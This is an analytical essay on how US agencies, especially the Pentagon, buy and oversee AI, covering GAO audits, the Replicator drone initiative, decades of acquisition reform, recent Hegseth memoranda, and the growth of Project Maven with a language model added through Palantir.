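GAO's April 2026 study is the most detailed public account of how US agencies buy AI. The auditors examined 13 purchases: four at DOD, four at the Department of Homeland Security, three at VA and two at the General Services Administration (GSA). They read 44 contracts and agreements, awarded between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials involved. The purchases ranged from face matching at airport security to software that detects seizures. GAO chose them for variety, so they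 illustrate how agencies buy AI but not how common any practice is.

The auditors found agencies choosing between two options in each of four respects.

| Choice | Case for the first option | Case for the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Agency-directed or vendor-driven | Deliberate planning, with AI terms that match the agency's need | New capabilities sooner |
| Ordinary contract or other transaction agreement | More accountability and transparency | Flexibility over timing, accounting and intellectual property |
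| Custom contract or existing one | Suits a specific need that calls for close agency involvement | Speed, and often prices that another agency has already negotiated |
| Service or product | Continuing support and assessment as the model changes | GAO reports no particular advantage |

Other transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, are the main way around the delays described above. In July 2025 DOD signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. Ordinary contracts include many protections by default, such as clauses that let the government examine a contractor's costs. In an other transaction agreement, officials must decide which protections to include. An experienced negotiator can write better terms than the standard ones, but an inexperienced one may leave out a protection. GAO had earlier warned that these agreements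 risk reducing accountability and transparency. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, has advised that AI used for high-stakes decisions may need more transparency than usual.

Existing contracts also save time. GSA runs catalogues in which approved vendors list products and prices, so an agency can place an order without running a full competition. Executive orders in the spring of 2025 told agencies to buy commercial products where they could and to consolidate purchasing in GSA. Both instructions steer agencies towards AI they did not specify, on terms they did not write. Every agency that orders gets the same shared terms, whether they are good or poor. For USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots, GSA wrote contract language that sets out who owns the data and limits vendors' access to users' conversations. A small agency without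 its own lawyers for AI contracts would probably not have managed that alone.

Most of the agreements that GAO examined were for services, which makes sense for AI because somebody has to keep checking for model drift. Officials who ran some of the most sophisticated projects said that the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms. Buying services also means that the agency keeps paying and may depend on the vendor to find the vendor's own mistakes.

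GAO thought it was too soon to say which approaches would work best. A senior GSA official compared the current market to the search engines of the early 2000s, and advised agencies not to commit to the AI equivalent of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. By that reasoning, buying several small tools on short contracts is a sensible hedge, since an agency that bought a single large system in 2024 might now regret it.

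### AI that nobody required

GSA never wrote a requirement for the chatbot that came with its maintenance software, so nobody had to say beforehand how often it should answer correctly, which questions it should pass to a person, or who would notice if its answers got worse. GSA could still set such standards later, but by then it would already have the product and a signed contract with the vendor.

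Errors in medical software can do more harm than wrong answers about building maintenance, which are mostly a nuisance. VA acquired medical software with AI features through an order from a GSA catalogue, and GAO also cites this as an example of industry bringing in a capability without a specific AI requirement. Vendors have a strong incentive to sell this way. Companies produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, according to a Stanford University count cited by GAO, so agencies often learn what is possible from vendors. Hospitals and city governments face the same sales methods, and not every vendor tells them what it has added.

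When a contract lacks terms for AI, an agency can lose testing, among other things. In one of GAO's cases, this happened to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) after it bought its planning tool through an existing contract.

A contract's data rights determine who may use and share what an AI system produces. FEMA bought a model that assessed damage to buildings from aerial images, but it did not obtain certain data rights when it awarded the contract. As a result, officials could not share the results with the states and other federal agencies involved in disaster recovery. DOD has reported that missing data rights in past weapons purchases made equipment less ready for use and more expensive to maintain.

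Accuracy checks suffer too. FEMA staff noticed that the damage model had trouble telling types of dwelling apart, and they expected mistakes on images from regions unlike those in its training data. They told the vendor but kept no record, and FEMA extended the arrangement for another 12 months. Another FEMA team using the same contract after a hurricane could have trusted the model more than their colleagues did. By February 2026 the agency had retired both tools.

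FEMA chose the planning tool behind these problems itself, to meet its own need. Project Maven was also a government initiative, and DOD first funded it without well-defined requirements in order to move fast. Officials later found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliveries because the contracts did not specify them. An agency in a hurry can therefore be just as careless about terms when it starts a purchase itself as when a vendor prompts it. This gives some support to the common-cause claim that haste, not separate buying, weakens oversight.

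Maven's managers learned from this. They added more precise AI requirements to each new round of contracts, including terms on data ownership, and gave several vendors small contracts to prove themselves before making larger commitments. For USAi, GSA also tested several vendors' models before awarding long contracts, and it reused terms that had worked elsewhere. It chose to pay by use instead of buying a licence for every employee, because most would not use the service much. Both teams bought AI in small steps and got better at it, but each learned mainly from its own experience. Officials at all the agencies GAO studied said they had to work out how to buy AI on their own, and that tested contract terms from other buyers would have helped.

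### Has the Pentagon written the missing guidance?

DOD has known about this problem since at least June 2023, when GAO reported that many parts of the department were buying, developing or using AI, but that the department had no overall guidance on how to buy it and no timetable for producing any. The services had no guidance of their own either, and their officials said that guidance would help. GAO had also asked 13 private companies how they acquired AI. Some stressed the need to settle intellectual property and data rights during negotiations, rights that FEMA later missed.

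GAO made one recommendation each to the department, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, and DOD agreed to all four. But the services were to write their guidance after the department wrote its own, so the department's delay held them up too. By May 2025 the CDAO had published a strategy for adopting AI and drafted an aid for decision-makers, and GAO rated the department's recommendation as partially addressed. The other three remained open. The Navy had promised an update within 90 days of the CDAO's AI strategy, the Air Force was aiming for January 2026, and the Army had given no date. A June 2022 DOD strategy had also called for a toolkit with standard contract clauses on testing, monitoring and data rights, which officials were still developing in September 2025.

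Since then the department has issued orders about buying AI, mostly to speed it up. The Secretary's memorandum of January 2026 makes delivering the newest models to users within 30 days of public release a primary criterion in procurement. It also requires programme managers to insist on interfaces that let outside firms connect their products without the main contractor's help, which could make it easier to join separate tools and to replace a bad one. Congress has required a department-wide policy on AI security. But Courtney argued in April 2026 that neither the memorandum nor the law includes instructions for the services on how to carry it out, and that the gaps GAO found in 2023 persist. The Air Force has a detailed guidebook for buying AI, written with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it is informal and programme offices use it inconsistently.

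A Pentagon buyer may have firmer instructions about how recent a model must be than about what the contract should say when the model fails.

### Replicator

Replicator shows how these pressures affect a single large initiative with an unusually powerful sponsor. Hicks announced it in August 2023, promising to give US forces thousands of uncrewed systems in domains such as air and sea within two years. The systems were to be autonomous and "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing them. Hicks hoped that large numbers of them would help offset China's ability to build more ships and missiles than the United States. The initiative later put much of its effort into software that would let different drones work together.

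Replicator had no new fund of its own. Aditi Kumar, then DIU's second-in-command, said at an event recorded in Brookings' *Replicator and Beyond* (2025) that Hicks's team thought DOD already had enough money, some of it in programmes that would not spend it by the end of the year. Moving money to a new purpose is called reprogramming, and it needs approval from Congress above a certain amount. Kumar said much of the money for the first round came from the services' budgets and some from DIU. Seapower's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* gives a total of about $500 million for fiscal year 2024, including some $300 million that Congress provided in response to the reprogramming request. DOD asked for another $500 million for 2025.

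Congress also influenced who would do the buying. Hicks and Sherman read the Senate appropriators' July 2023 report as offering cooperation if the money came through established channels and the services ran the programmes, instead of Hicks's office or a new joint body. Hicks had her own reason to accept, because a previous defence secretary, Robert Gates, had used a central task force to get surveillance aircraft to Iraq and Afghanistan quickly, but this had hardly changed the services' purchasing offices. So the services nominated systems and led the purchases, regional commanders worked out how to use the systems, and the Pentagon's research office handled testing. DIU brought them together in a monthly working group. Hicks and the military's second-highest officer chaired a more senior committee that met quarterly.

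Under these rules, the easiest system to choose was one that a service was already buying. The largest item was the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, or small drone that circles until it finds a target and then explodes against it. It came in through an existing Army munitions programme, according to sources quoted in DefenseScoop's *Army acquisition chief hopeful that Congress will grant reprogramming request for Replicator*. At the end of Hicks's term, Air Force Times' *The Pentagon's ‘Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* quoted a congressional aide as saying that the Switchblade would make up over half of the 2,500 to 3,000 systems DOD planned to deliver.

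The Switchblade drone has a range of 24 miles and was built to destroy armoured vehicles, but Replicator, the programme that ordered it, was meant mainly to deter China across the Pacific. Once the drones were on order, commanders still had to decide where to station them within reach of a fight. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who led US forces in the region, suggested putting them on ships. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) also raises the question of whether the chosen systems can operate at the distances a Pacific war would involve.

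The second round gave the services' existing plans even more weight. Except for shared software, Hicks required whoever nominated a system to find the money for it. The rule was meant to make nominators take responsibility, and they did keep nominating. But a service is unlikely to pay for a system it does not already want. The Marine Corps received a different loitering munition, the Altius-600. The Department of War also announced the selection of the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, for which four vendors were building prototypes.

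The budget was probably not the only reason the Switchblade was chosen, since a two-year deadline would have favoured a weapon already in production under almost any system of buying. Kumar said the team also bet on some unproven systems to bring in new manufacturers. One fast-track request for prototypes drew over 100 applications, according to the Department of War, and by November 2024 more than 30 companies had won awards, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. The structure narrowed the choice of drones much more than the choice of suppliers.

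This funding arrangement also made the initiative harder for outsiders to follow. An ordinary programme of record would have had a public budget line with a total that anyone could question. Congress and DOD instead spread the money across many lines and agreed not to say which, because naming them would have revealed to China what the United States was buying. The 2024 spending law gave a figure of "more than $200,000,000", which Hicks and Sherman say was deliberately lower than the real one. Committees received a classified spending plan and staff gave dozens of briefings, but some members of Congress complained that they had trouble getting information, and the Congressional Research Service still lists this as an issue.

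### Hundreds, not thousands

Replicator missed its target. In August 2025, when the two years ran out, T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until that summer, said at the Brookings event that troops had received hundreds of drones by the time he left, with thousands more on contract. Soon afterwards, a DIU official told reporters that DIU had fielded "hundreds, not multiple 1,000s", but considered the problem solved and was handing the work over to a service (Aviation Today, 2025). The exact figure is classified. Hicks and Sherman say the effort was on track when they left office in January 2025 and that they do not know what happened next.

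The shortfall has several plausible causes. The budget process failed in a way Hicks's team had not planned for. Congress passed the 2024 defence budget six months late and never passed a regular one for 2025, so DOD operated under a continuing resolution all that year. Current and former officials told The Washington Times (2025) that turf wars and infighting had sometimes slowed progress. A Belfer Center study of Replicator (2025) lists budget reprogramming and resistance from the military services among the key challenges. Manufacturing problems may also have contributed. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, reported that only three firms had so far filled their orders in a later Pentagon drone purchase. But Kumar thought Replicator's quantities had been too small to put much strain on supply chains, so parts shortages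 explain its shortfall less well than the budget problems and infighting do.

The drones themselves mostly had a service to look after them. The software that was supposed to connect them did not. Kumar said that her team had at first concentrated on getting hardware out, and realised only later that the harder problem was software. Before companies could train systems to work together, Allen's colleagues had to spend about six months gathering test and operational data from across the department into a few places. DOD hired seven companies to provide software for autonomy and for command and control. This software served every service, while the services did the buying. Kumar described the question that this left open: "Who owns that? Who's going to maintain the C2?" (C2 is command and control.)

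Later in 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Special Operations Command body led by a Marine general. This put one organisation in charge of the initiative two years after its launch, when the services had already chosen most of the drones.

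## What has sixty years of acquisition reform changed?

Since the 1960s, officials have been trying to reform the buying rules that shaped Replicator. If piecemeal adoption comes from the way DOD buys things, the results of those reforms can help show whether new rules could make its AI purchases fit together. Most of the record concerns ships, aircraft and missiles, but AI purchases pass through many of the same offices and budget lines.

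*Defense Acquisition Reform, 1960–2009* (Fox, 2011), an official Army history by a former assistant secretary of the Army, counted more than 27 major studies of the subject in that period. It found that they reached mostly the same conclusions and made similar recommendations. By its end, large programmes still took ten years or more to deliver less than planned, often at two to three times the planned cost.

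### Tighter control, then looser

Reformers have moved back and forth between control and flexibility. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, moved decisions into his own office. David Packard, deputy secretary from 1969, handed many of them back to the services. In the mid-1980s, amid charges of fraud and waste, Packard returned to chair a presidential commission, and the defence department gained an under secretary in charge of all its buying. In 1992 GAO reviewed several hundred weapons reports and found that cost increases of 20 to 40% were still common.

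William Perry, defence secretary from 1994, thought the problem with defence acquisition was too many rules. One factory had to follow eight different soldering specifications, five of them for the government. Perry required managers to get permission to use military standards, whereas previously they had needed it to use commercial ones. Congress passed a streamlining law in 1994, with a House vote of 425 to 0. By 1996 DOD had cut its main acquisition rules from almost 900 pages to 140, but the 2001 edition had about 250.

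One of the 1990s reforms did join decisions together. Pentagon staff had typically begun checking a programme's work six months before each major decision. Paul Kaminski, the under secretary for acquisition, put them on teams with the programme's managers from the start, so that they could settle problems while the design was still cheap to change. As part of the same package, he reduced other checks by telling inspectors to rely almost entirely on self-governance by contractors with a good record, which worried DOD's inspector general.

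RAND, a research organisation, later studied 63 of the decade's initiatives for the Army. The 2001 rules mentioned fewer than half of them. RAND did not measure whether the reforms cut costs or delays, but it interviewed more than 30 people who ran Army programmes. They approved of the aims and liked some of the changes, such as fewer compulsory reports. A senior deputy said the reforms had produced policies but had not "made anything faster, better, or cheaper". Another deputy said staff had left a contract vague to finish it quickly, and the contractor was now charging heavily for changes. Some senior staff feared that the looser rules would bring back the waste and fraud that had prompted the 1980s reforms.

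### Three more attempts

Congress used the defence act for fiscal 2016 to set up the Section 809 Panel, a group of 16 experts, to simplify the rules and help DOD buy from a fast-moving commercial market. The panel made 98 recommendations and drafted text to implement each. By the time it closed in July 2019, Congress or DOD had implemented 15, and another 12 were before Congress. Bertuca (2019), in *Pentagon mostly backs Section 809 panel's reform ideas*, reported that DOD supported most of the proposals but wanted more research on some, including a simpler way to choose suppliers of commercial products. The panel also wanted DOD to manage weapons in portfolios instead of one programme at a time, which Congress did not write into law until 2025.

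In 2020 DOD divided its standard process into several pathways, so that software no longer had to follow the same steps as an aircraft carrier. GAO's audit of the change, *DOD Acquisition Reform* (2024), found that DOD's efforts "have yet to improve average delivery time" (quoted in Bertuca, *Watchdog finds DOD reforms have not sped up slow acquisition process*, 2024). According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), some programmes had started on a rapid pathway with technology that needed longer to develop. DOD plans to spend at least $49 billion on 23 of the most expensive programmes on that pathway. Major weapons take 12 years on average to arrive, and GAO expects that average to rise.

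Separate pathways can also divide a system that needs to work as a whole. For example, the software and hardware of the Army's command platform, NGC2, fall under different rules. This lets each part move at its own speed, but somebody still has to coordinate the schedules and tests.

Congress also created a commission on the defence budget process, which reported in March 2024. It concluded that the process was too slow and rigid for current technology, and proposed a new system with fewer, broader budget lines and more freedom to carry money into the next year. DOD could adopt some of the recommendations itself, but broader lines require appropriators to give up some control. In June 2026 GAO was still criticising a process that makes DOD secure money years ahead, before it fully understands what a programme will involve.

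### Why reforms fade

A common explanation is that Congress or the department adds a rule after a failure, and staff learn that following every rule is safer than using their judgement. Congress also controls money line by line, so managers cannot easily fund a change of course. AEI's *Durable Defense* (2026) likewise blames incentives that favour continuity over experiment and reinforce a risk-averse culture.

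Fox provides evidence for much of this. The Army managers whom RAND interviewed had orders to innovate and take risks, but no new authority to move money between budget categories when a risk turned out badly. They also complained that lawyers, testers and finance staff could block a reform without being accountable for the result. Extra rules did not always give overseers better information. When Congress made DOD certify the cost and reliability of an air-to-air missile in the 1980s, the information became less reliable, according to a panel of the National Academy of Public Administration.

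But Fox gives more weight to the rewards for starting programmes and keeping them going. A service wins support by promising high performance on an optimistic schedule. Contractors bid low, expecting to earn more from later changes. Bad news threatens everyone involved, so they are slow to report it. In April 1990, for example, the Navy withheld accurate information about its A-12 attack aircraft from a review by the defence secretary. Managers have particular reason to resist operational tests, because they do not control them and a poor result could endanger the programme.

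Opponents could also wait for a reform's sponsor to leave, because senior political appointees in acquisition stayed 18 months on average. Even a defence secretary may lack the power to stop a weapon. Congress paid for the Marine Corps' Harrier jet and Osprey aircraft after defence secretaries had left them out of their budget requests.

### The waste audit

These explanations lead to different advice. If rules are the main cause of delay, removing them should help. If the main cause is the reward for starting early and reporting success, removing rules could leave that reward in place, and might remove the checks that would have exposed a bad programme.

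GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), an audit of waste, supports the second explanation more strongly. It describes programmes that "fail slow". DOD awards large development contracts early and commits money quickly so that other programmes do not get it, and officials often count spending as success. Programmes pass early reviews on paperwork and promises, with incomplete knowledge. That fits the complaint about compliance, since a programme can pass a review without showing that the product works.

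Several of GAO's cases began with too little checking. The Navy committed over $3.4 billion to build six frigates before it had finished the basic design, and in November 2025 it stopped work on four of them. The Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets that did not meet soldiers' needs and will now go into storage. Letting sailors and soldiers try an early version before the large order might have prevented these problems, though more paperwork might not have.

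The audit also includes a warning against solving fragmentation with one large system. The Space Force spent 13 years and more than $7 billion on new software to control GPS satellites, then cancelled it in April 2026 and decided to improve the old system. This supports the containment claim that small, separate efforts keep failures small, at least financially.

GAO recommends a method it has seen in leading companies. They build the simplest version customers would value, reconsider the case for it at least every six months, and save the largest payments until they have validated the design. They also keep a shared body of data, which GAO calls a digital thread, so that designers, testers, manufacturers and users work from the same information. An office that buys AI one tool at a time may take similar small steps without the shared data, and the next office may then repeat its mistakes.

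GAO chose these companies because they succeed, so its sample leaves out any firms that used the same method and failed. A company can also abandon a product more easily than the Air Force can abandon its nuclear missiles. The comparison is therefore better evidence that frequent checks are compatible with speed than that DOD would match the companies' results.

### Portfolios in place of programmes

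The newest reforms began on 7 November 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to overhaul weapons buying. A second memorandum the same day abolished the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, through which officers from all the services reviewed proposed requirements. Hegseth gave each military department 90 days to start reviewing its own process.

The joint system was the formal place for one service to notice that another was asking for something similar or incompatible, so abolishing it removes a check between services as well as a delay. The check had not worked well for shared networks, since GAO found the services working largely in isolation on their joint command network while the system was still in force. Abolition does not affect many AI tools, because DOD had already exempted programmes on the software pathway. It will matter more for weapons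 that contain AI, unless the department's remaining reviews, which now concentrate on larger questions, catch the conflicts.

Hegseth also replaced programme executive officers, who supervised groups of programmes, with portfolio acquisition executives. Crowell & Moring's *Highlighting Key Takeaways from the Pentagon Acquisition Transformation Strategy* says that each will lead specialists in acquisition, contracting, engineering and testing, and may move funds and trade one requirement against another. The services have two years to switch. *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives to Transform Acquisition Process and Defense Industrial Base* says that contracting officers will report to these executives and that programme managers will serve at least four years. Longer tenure for programme managers addresses one of Fox's oldest complaints, but it does not keep the politicians who sponsor a reform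 in office.

Congress wrote the new executives' positions into the defence act for fiscal 2026, which makes them harder for the next secretary to drop than if they rested only on a memorandum. The act gives the executives authority over the plans, budgets and execution of their assigned programmes. It requires them to develop products in repeated short cycles and lets them change or end a development effort.

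Of these changes, portfolios do the most to join up decisions. An executive for ground vehicles could buy one targeting tool for several vehicles, whereas the Army now lets the office that manages each vehicle choose its own. Helicopters would probably fall under another executive, so a tool for both would still need an agreement between portfolios. The executive comes close to being an owner, with the authority and money to stop a hazard, but only inside the portfolio.

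Combining these powers also weakens a check, because the executive will now lead some of the people whose findings could cause a delay, while superiors review the executive's progress on speed every month. Independent operational testers remain outside the portfolio, but they have fewer staff. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) links workforce cuts to weapons with undocumented shortfalls reaching troops.

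GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* report on the requirements and portfolio reforms, published on 3 December 2026, was the first audit of the services' plans. It found that the plans gave other interested offices a say in portfolio managers' decisions but did not give the managers full power to make trade-offs. Some services hesitated to hand over that power. They also had difficulty combining requirements, funding and buying, which separate processes had handled for decades. The audit covered only plans, so it cannot show whether portfolios produce better weapons. It suggests that the services are adopting the portfolio manager title faster than they are giving its holders the intended authority.

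The reforms may also increase the number of parts that integrators have to join. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* calls for more companies to build military equipment and for making it easier for new ones to enter the market. More suppliers can increase competition and make it easier to replace a bad tool, but integrators will have more connections to check.

### The Barrier Removal Board

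On 9 January 2026 the department issued three more memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises. One of them, the AI strategy, set the 30-day target for delivering newly released models to users. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*, meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery.

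Hegseth named the barriers in a speech three days later. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* lists them as obstacles to data sharing, security approval, testing and contracting. The department would now treat them as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

Most of this speeds up separate decisions. Security approval alone usually takes months, so a 30-day target leaves DOD two honest ways to comply: it can approve a platform in advance and add new models under that approval, or it can waive some of the work. The first could be safe for an office chatbot, if testers check the new model as well as the platform. It is riskier where other software depends on the model's output, because a new model can behave in ways that invalidate the old tests. The target does not distinguish between these uses.

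The strategy does encourage some joining up of tools, since easier data sharing and the open interfaces it requires would both help an integrator. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, another of the January memoranda gave the Pentagon's technology chief sole authority to align offices such as the Defense Innovation Unit and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. But the services, which buy most of the tools, only had to submit plans for organising their laboratories and innovation hubs.

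Congress fought over a similar waiver in 1994. The Senate's original streamlining bill would have let the defence secretary waive operational tests that would be unreasonably expensive or cause unwarranted delay. Opponents called it the "Mack-truck loophole", and the final law left the testing requirements largely intact. The new board cannot waive statutes, so that decision still protects tests of major weapons. It protects much less against hurried adoption of small AI tools, because the testing law mainly covers major programmes and department policy governs much of the rest.

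The board might still be useful for system-level safety because few other bodies would see requests about so many different tools in one place. Its members could notice that two offices had asked to skip tests on products that feed each other. But its job is to remove delay, and its published powers don't require it to look for combined effects or check what happened after a waiver.

### Faster buying in Britain

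The United Kingdom has long used special purchasing routes for urgent needs. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Ministry of Defence bought protected vehicles and other equipment as "urgent operational requirements", largely with money from the Treasury's reserve instead of the defence budget. Troops got what they needed sooner, but the ministry later had to decide item by item what to keep, and find money for maintenance, training and spare parts. As with the US valley of death, people who had not made the purchase had to deal with the long-term questions.

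Britain's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 tried to make fast buying routine. It allowed up to two years to sign contracts for major platforms, one year for upgrades and three months for commercial technology, and called for at least 10% of the equipment budget to go to novel technologies. A new National Armaments Director leads buying across the ministry and could coordinate its decisions, but the three-month route mainly speeds up decisions made separately.

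The American 30-day target ends when users have the model, so testing and security approval must fit inside it. The British limits end when the ministry signs a contract, so a team could meet its deadline and still test for as long as it needed, although it would already be committed to a supplier. The British reforms are too recent to show whether teams will use that time.

### One office for the F-35

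The F-35 fighter suggests that divided responsibility is not the main cause of failure. A single joint office has run the programme for the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps since the main development contract in 2001, yet DOD finished the original development programme only in March 2024. GAO puts the delay at over a decade and the extra cost at $250 billion. In recent years the office also paid contractors hundreds of millions of dollars to improve punctuality, but they could deliver an aircraft up to 60 days late and still earn part of the fee.

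Central authority did not remove the incentives Fox describes. The office had to satisfy three services that needed three versions of the aircraft, including one that lands vertically. DOD started buying aircraft years before it had finished testing, so engineers had to modify jets already in service. Once so many services, allies and congressional districts depended on the programme, cancelling it was hardly a realistic threat.

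The case is weaker evidence against a single owner than it looks from the figures. Three separate fighters might have cost more, and programmes under one service have also overrun. The Air Force's estimate for its new nuclear missile, Sentinel, has risen by nearly $35 billion. Cost and delay are also poor measures of safety, since an aircraft may be late because testers found a fault.

The shared programme had an advantage for safety. After an F-35 crashed in South Carolina in September 2018, the US services and foreign operators suspended flights while they inspected a fuel tube in every aircraft's engine. They could do this quickly because they flew versions of one aircraft, with a common engine and an office that kept track of who had it. An army that found a dangerous fault in an AI model would first have to find out which of its tools used that model.

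## How did Project Maven and the Pentagon's chatbots spread?

The Pentagon had to make such a search in 2026. On 5 March its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to remove the products of one AI company, Anthropic, from all systems and networks, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The cause was a dispute over contract terms rather than a fault in the company's model, Claude, but officials still had to find out where the model was in use. One place was the Maven Smart System, the software US commanders were using to choose targets in Iran. Project Maven had started years before Claude existed, and Claude had come in through a supplier. Meanwhile, the military services had been adopting their own office chatbots.

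### Maven finds a new customer

Bob Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven in 2017 with a memo that created a small team and gave it a budget. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) traces what happened next, mainly from interviews. The team sat in the Pentagon's intelligence office under Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel with experience in intelligence and acquisition. Responsibility was simple at this stage because Work had approved and funded the project and Cukor answered for the results.

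Google worked on Maven at first but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested against its role in military AI. The Pentagon continued the project, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main industry partner, according to CSIS.

Maven's purpose changed more quietly. The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with the team, which suited a project that sorted drone video. But Cukor wanted AI to connect intelligence with operations, and he found willing partners in General Michael Kurilla of the XVIII Airborne Corps and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's officer for AI in artillery. Money that the intelligence community had expected to spend on analysis went instead towards helping artillery find and strike targets. Probasco's interviewees described friction between the two communities, some of it probably about the money.

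Much of Maven's contract work came under a broad agency announcement, an open call for research proposals, which let the team set goals instead of fixed requirements. Probasco credits this flexibility with allowing Maven to change direction. It also meant nobody had to defend a new requirement to a wider audience when the project's purpose changed.

### Ninety days at a time

The Maven Smart System puts data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, mark possible targets. Soldiers check these targets, and the software sends strike requests up the chain of command and on to a unit that can fire. The corps developed its version through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets.

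Companies worked in 90-day cycles, in which they built or changed a feature, tested it, gave it to soldiers and collected the soldiers' feedback. The cycles matched the corps's exercise calendar, so developers found out quickly whether an idea worked. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and interviewees put the number as high as 70. ECS Federal, a defence contractor, served as integrator, signing companies up as subcontractors and dropping them when they were no longer useful. Sometimes the programme gave two or more companies the same task and compared the results. Another firm, MORSE Corporation, ran continuous tests.

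The Army Research Laboratory managed the main contracts, and 70% of the funding came through its broad agency announcement. The companies paid for some of the work themselves. Several started before they had a contract, and some took part at a loss because they believed in the mission or wanted to improve their products. This saved the Pentagon money, but it hid part of the cost and favoured firms that could afford to wait for payment.

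Kurilla judged O'Callaghan and Cukor by how efficiently the corps could strike targets, rather than by whether the software met its development milestones. Within the corps, O'Callaghan came close to being the system's owner. He understood all of it, set its goals and ran the exercises that tested it, although most of the money came through other offices. Soldiers who noticed that an algorithm had become less accurate in changing weather could take the problem to its developers, who improved it. Operators also switched off algorithms whose accuracy had fallen. The software restricted what each user could see according to role and clearance, a control that the Army's security official found missing from the NGC2 prototype in 2025.

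This is good evidence for the containment claim that small, frequent trials catch faults while they are still easy to fix. But the method relied on developers and experienced operators working side by side, and sharing the software was easier than sharing the people. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the Maven team had managed its contracts successfully, and mainly recommended that it write down its methods so that others could use them. Probasco noted in 2024 that companies joining the work still found no single point of contact and no experienced programme office.

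### What the exercises measured

The best-known result from Scarlet Dragon is that a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the US cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco reports this as an achievement of the corps, and left out operational details because the system was in use. Her team attended a development exercise in June 2023 and interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors over the following months, but they studied how the software was developed and did not test it.

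The comparison has other limits. The corps was firing at practice targets, while the Iraq cell was fighting a war against people who were trying to hide. The figure of 20 covers the members of the corps's cell, but company engineers also worked alongside soldiers during the exercises. Even if the real ratio were ten to one instead of a hundred to one, the saving in labour would still be large, but the ratio doesn't measure how many of the chosen targets were the right ones.

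*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the same corps found Maven correctly identified objects 60% of the time in 2024, against 84% for human analysts in the same evaluations. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI. The paper does not separate objects the software missed from objects it mislabelled, a distinction that matters when the object is an occupied building. The figure predates newer models, and the Pentagon has published nothing to show whether the gap has since closed.

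These two results are compatible, because software can be much faster than analysts but less accurate. The arrangement may still work well if people catch the software's mistakes. The most useful figure, which neither result provides, would be the accuracy of soldiers and software together, at the speed they work in a war, compared with that of analysts alone.

More recent numbers also measure speed. Steckler reports that an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, said computer vision had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude raised it to 5,000. No auditor has published a check of the official's figures. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody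 inside or outside the programme can say how many of its identifications in that campaign were correct.

### Two agencies, then one

In 2022 the Biden administration divided Maven. NGA took the imagery work, including building computer-vision models. The CDAO paid for the Smart System's licences and managed its text-based functions. Part of Maven became a programme of record at NGA, but the version the corps had developed did not, and in 2024 it still had no guaranteed long-term funding.

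Suppose an analyst saw a yellow box on the screen around a building that the software had labelled as a weapons store. The label might come from an NGA model, and the screen from Palantir under a licence paid for by the CDAO. The picture would be one of many feeds, as US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The analyst would accept or reject the label, and a commander would approve the strike. If the label was wrong, NGA could improve the model, the CDAO could press Palantir to change the screen and the command could retrain its analysts, but none of them was in charge of the whole process.

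Maven kept growing after the split. It had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, when the Pentagon raised the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract to more than $1 billion. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months, and CSIS infers from this that it has reached roughly 80,000. Users include the Joint Staff, regional commands, intelligence agencies and NATO allies.

On 9 March 2026, nine days after the war with Iran began, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Smart System become a programme of record. He gave the department 30 days to move oversight of the system entirely to the CDAO. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for the Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related platform for managing battles.

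Feinberg's order put money and authority over the software in one place, which closed the most obvious gap left by the 2022 split. By then, tens of thousands of people were already using the system, and it had helped to run an air campaign. The order may not settle who controls Maven. The project also includes work beyond the Smart System, such as the automated target recognition that feeds it, and CSIS describes the transfer only for the Smart System. Feinberg also asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to study moving the software again, into a possible programme office for the joint command network. Military commanders remain responsible for strikes whichever office manages the software.

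### A language model comes in through the integrator

By 2024 Palantir was the main supplier of the software that joined the Smart System's parts. Its Artificial Intelligence Platform lets customers connect a language model to their own data. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude to classified networks through this platform, and Claude became the language model behind the Smart System. Claude let users ask the system questions in ordinary English. Sean Batir, formerly Maven's chief technology officer at NGA, has said that language models can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time.

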